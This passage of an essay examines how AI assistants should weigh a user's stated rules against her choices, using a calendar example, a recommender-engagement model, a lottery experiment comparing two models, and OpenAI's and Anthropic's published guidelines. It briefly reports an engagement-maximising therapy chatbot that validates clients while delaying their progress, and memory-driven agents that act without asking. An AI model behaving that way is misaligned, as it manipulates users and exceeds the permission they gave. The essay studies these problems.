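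Test designers know that a simulated user's preference changed, since they programmed the change, but Dana's calendar has no such answer key. If developers train assistants mainly on such changes, the assistants may learn to treat every broken rule as a change of mind, including the lapses that the user most wanted help with.

### When an earlier self may bind a later one

If Dana accepts the fourth meeting herself, the assistant has to decide whether her rule gives it any right to interfere. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The crew have good reason to follow his earlier orders, because he foresaw the temptation, told them how to respond to his pleas, and gave up his freedom only until the ship had passed.

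Dana's instruction, "Keep my evenings free," is weaker because it covers how to handle invitations but doesn't authorize the assistant to overrule her when she accepts one. She could give it that authority by writing, "If I accept an evening meeting, wait until morning before you send my reply." This would give her time to reconsider a hasty acceptance and still let her take the meeting, but the late reply could lose her a meeting she really wanted.

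Even an explicit commitment should give way to important news that she hadn't foreseen, such as a client's emergency. The earlier self also isn't always wiser, as Carroll and colleagues' example of the therapy client shows. A commitment is more trustworthy when the person making it knew what would tempt them and planned around it, as Beth did when she took a route that avoided the doughnut shop.

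### Steering a system that maximises engagement

Dana can expect a well-designed assistant to try to follow her rule. A system that maximises engagement has a different goal, so its users have to behave so that it gains more engagement by giving them what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead users must plan to do this. Its model follows Kleinberg and colleagues in dividing each user into two systems: a reflective system 2, which decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and an impulsive system 1, which decides for how long.

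One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a stretch of calm music is worth 10 to her and a stretch of the singer's songs is worth 8. She listens to the singer for 40 minutes and to calm music for 20, so the platform favors the singer. It has no information on whether she is working or relaxing, and most of its listeners are relaxing.

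If she always listens, the platform keeps playing the singer. If she skips the singer once, she gets nothing that time, but the platform learns that she is working, because relaxed listeners don't skip the singer. It then plays calm music. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. Her totals are

Listen every time: 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ)

Skip the singer once: 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

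Skipping is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. In general, the horizon must be longer than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is what each kind of music is worth to her. Here that is 10/2 = 5 recommendations. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10. A listener who plans less far ahead goes on playing the singer, and the platform never finds out what she would rather hear. If enough listeners wanted calm music, the platform would start with it and none of them would need to plan.

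Now suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs her 0.2 in effort. The button tells the platform that she is working, so she no longer has to skip the singer completely. She does have to listen less than half the time. Otherwise the singer, who holds her attention for twice as long, would still be more profitable than calm music. By listening just under half the time and pressing the button, she gets about 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 instead of nothing while the singer is on. The horizon she needs falls to

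(10 − 3.8) / (10 − 8) = 3.1

The extra click therefore shortens it by 38%. The click helps less as the effort increases, and at an effort of 4 it wouldn't help at all.

The result is purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves. Both assumptions are doubtful in another of his examples, a therapy chatbot that keeps clients talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. A client who doesn't notice the delay has no reason to press the button, however little effort it takes.

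### What current models do

In the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang tested how two language models handled conflicting evidence. For each model, they found the cases where an agent that saw only a participant's written prompt predicted a different lottery from an agent that saw only the participant's past choices. They then gave an agent both the prompt and the choices.

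| Model | How often the two predictions differed | How often the agent with both followed the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 49% |

Ellis and Huang say the difference fits how the companies train their models. They say Anthropic's method prioritizes goals that users state, while OpenAI's reliance on human feedback doesn't prioritize them in the same way. They didn't test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways.

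In the experiment, predictions based on people's choices were three percentage points more accurate overall than predictions based on their words. The two predictions differed in 25% of cases, and one of them had to be right each time because each question had only two lotteries. Choices must therefore have been right in about 56% of the conflicts. Claude tended to follow people's words, which were slightly worse at predicting what they chose next. That could still be the right policy if those later choices contained mistakes.

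### What developers want their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its published rules, the Model Spec, around five values. These include "Be faithful to human intent" and "Facilitate human agency", according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that intent is the foundation, and that models have to understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. thezvi reports that if a user might not endorse her own request on reflection, the model should check with her.

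The new version also covers what a model may infer from earlier conversations. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. OpenAI treats users' comments and context as evidence of the style they prefer. But it doesn't want a model to slant its answers toward a particular point of view unless the user asks for that, even if the model guesses that the user would like it.

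In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to look for the goals behind them, including preferences that users might not think to mention. It also recognises a user's right "to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it the user's way.

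Anthropic also says that Claude should consider the wellbeing of the person it is helping. Claude should give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in her interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, unless she has said she wants to improve.

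Both companies reject literal obedience and appeal to what people would endorse on reflection. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the October revision, OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for user benefit, not revenue. The companies differ mainly in approach. thezvi describes OpenAI's rules as principles for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation, though it accepts that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate.

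Either document could justify asking Dana about the fourth invitation. Anthropic wants Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and OpenAI wants its model to check when a user might later regret a request. Neither test specifies how much doubt justifies an interruption. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Reversible actions, disclosure and correction

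Sometimes the assistant can avoid both asking a question and making a firm decision. It could accept the fourth meeting provisionally and tell Dana that she can cancel until noon. Suppose having to cancel is a loss of 0.2 to her. If she always notices the message and cancels whenever her evenings matter more, provisional acceptance is worth 0.69 − 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.63 at P(E) = 0.31, compared with 0.38 for accepting outright. A truthful answer to a question would be worth 0.69 minus the loss from interrupting her, so provisional acceptance is better if that loss is more than about 0.06.

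Provisional acceptance has less of an advantage if she misses messages. If she overlooks half of them, it is worth 0.50. It can also inconvenience her colleagues, who may rearrange their evenings before she cancels. The assistant must not treat her silence as approval, or every message she overlooks will count as evidence that she wants more evening meetings.

Disclosing what the assistant has inferred about a user helps her catch mistakes she would otherwise miss. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested whether remembered traits such as impatience or concern about cost affected tasks where they didn't apply. For example, an assistant might choose the cheapest courier for an urgent contract because its user once looked for cheap flights. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories led the models to choose worse settings 38–83% of the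 time, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to expose the problem, so these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. But neither warnings in the prompt nor filters to remove irrelevant memories fully solved it.

An assistant can also come to treat a remembered preference as permission. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, describes how a liking for fast checkout can build up over many conversations until the assistant buys without asking. Similarly, an assistant could take Dana's three acceptances as permission to accept evening meetings without telling her. A short note such as "I accepted this because you took the last three" would let her object.

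But notes take time to read, and if the assistant explains every minor inference, Dana will probably stop reading them. A note can also reveal something private. "You seem to find it hard to refuse your manager" might be accurate and useful, but she wouldn't want it to appear while she is sharing her screen at work.

Disclosure helps little unless Dana can change what the assistant has recorded. She may need to correct the record even if it was accurate at first. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how an assistant that repeatedly summarises its own notes can turn a mild preference into a strong one and eventually act against what the user wanted. "Prefers free evenings" might become "dislikes evening meetings" and then "never accepts evening meetings". If the assistant keeps Dana's original words and their date beside the summary, she can see where the summary went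 wrong.

Letting Dana correct the assistant's record of her has drawbacks. She has to spend time checking it, and she may replace an accurate but unwelcome description with a flattering one. If the assistant always accepts her edits, it loses what it could have learned from her choices, but if it keeps using an inference she deleted, she doesn't really control the record. One solution is for the assistant to act on her edits but remain free to point out later that her choices still conflict with them.

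For the fourth invitation, the assistant could combine these methods in one message. It would say that it is holding the slot until noon and that the meeting conflicts with her rule, then offer three buttons: "decline", "accept this one" and "change my rule". The assistant would learn much more from her choice than from another tap on "accept", because she would have just been reminded of the rule. But if she presses "accept this one" every week, the assistant will again have to work out whether she is making exceptions or lapsing.
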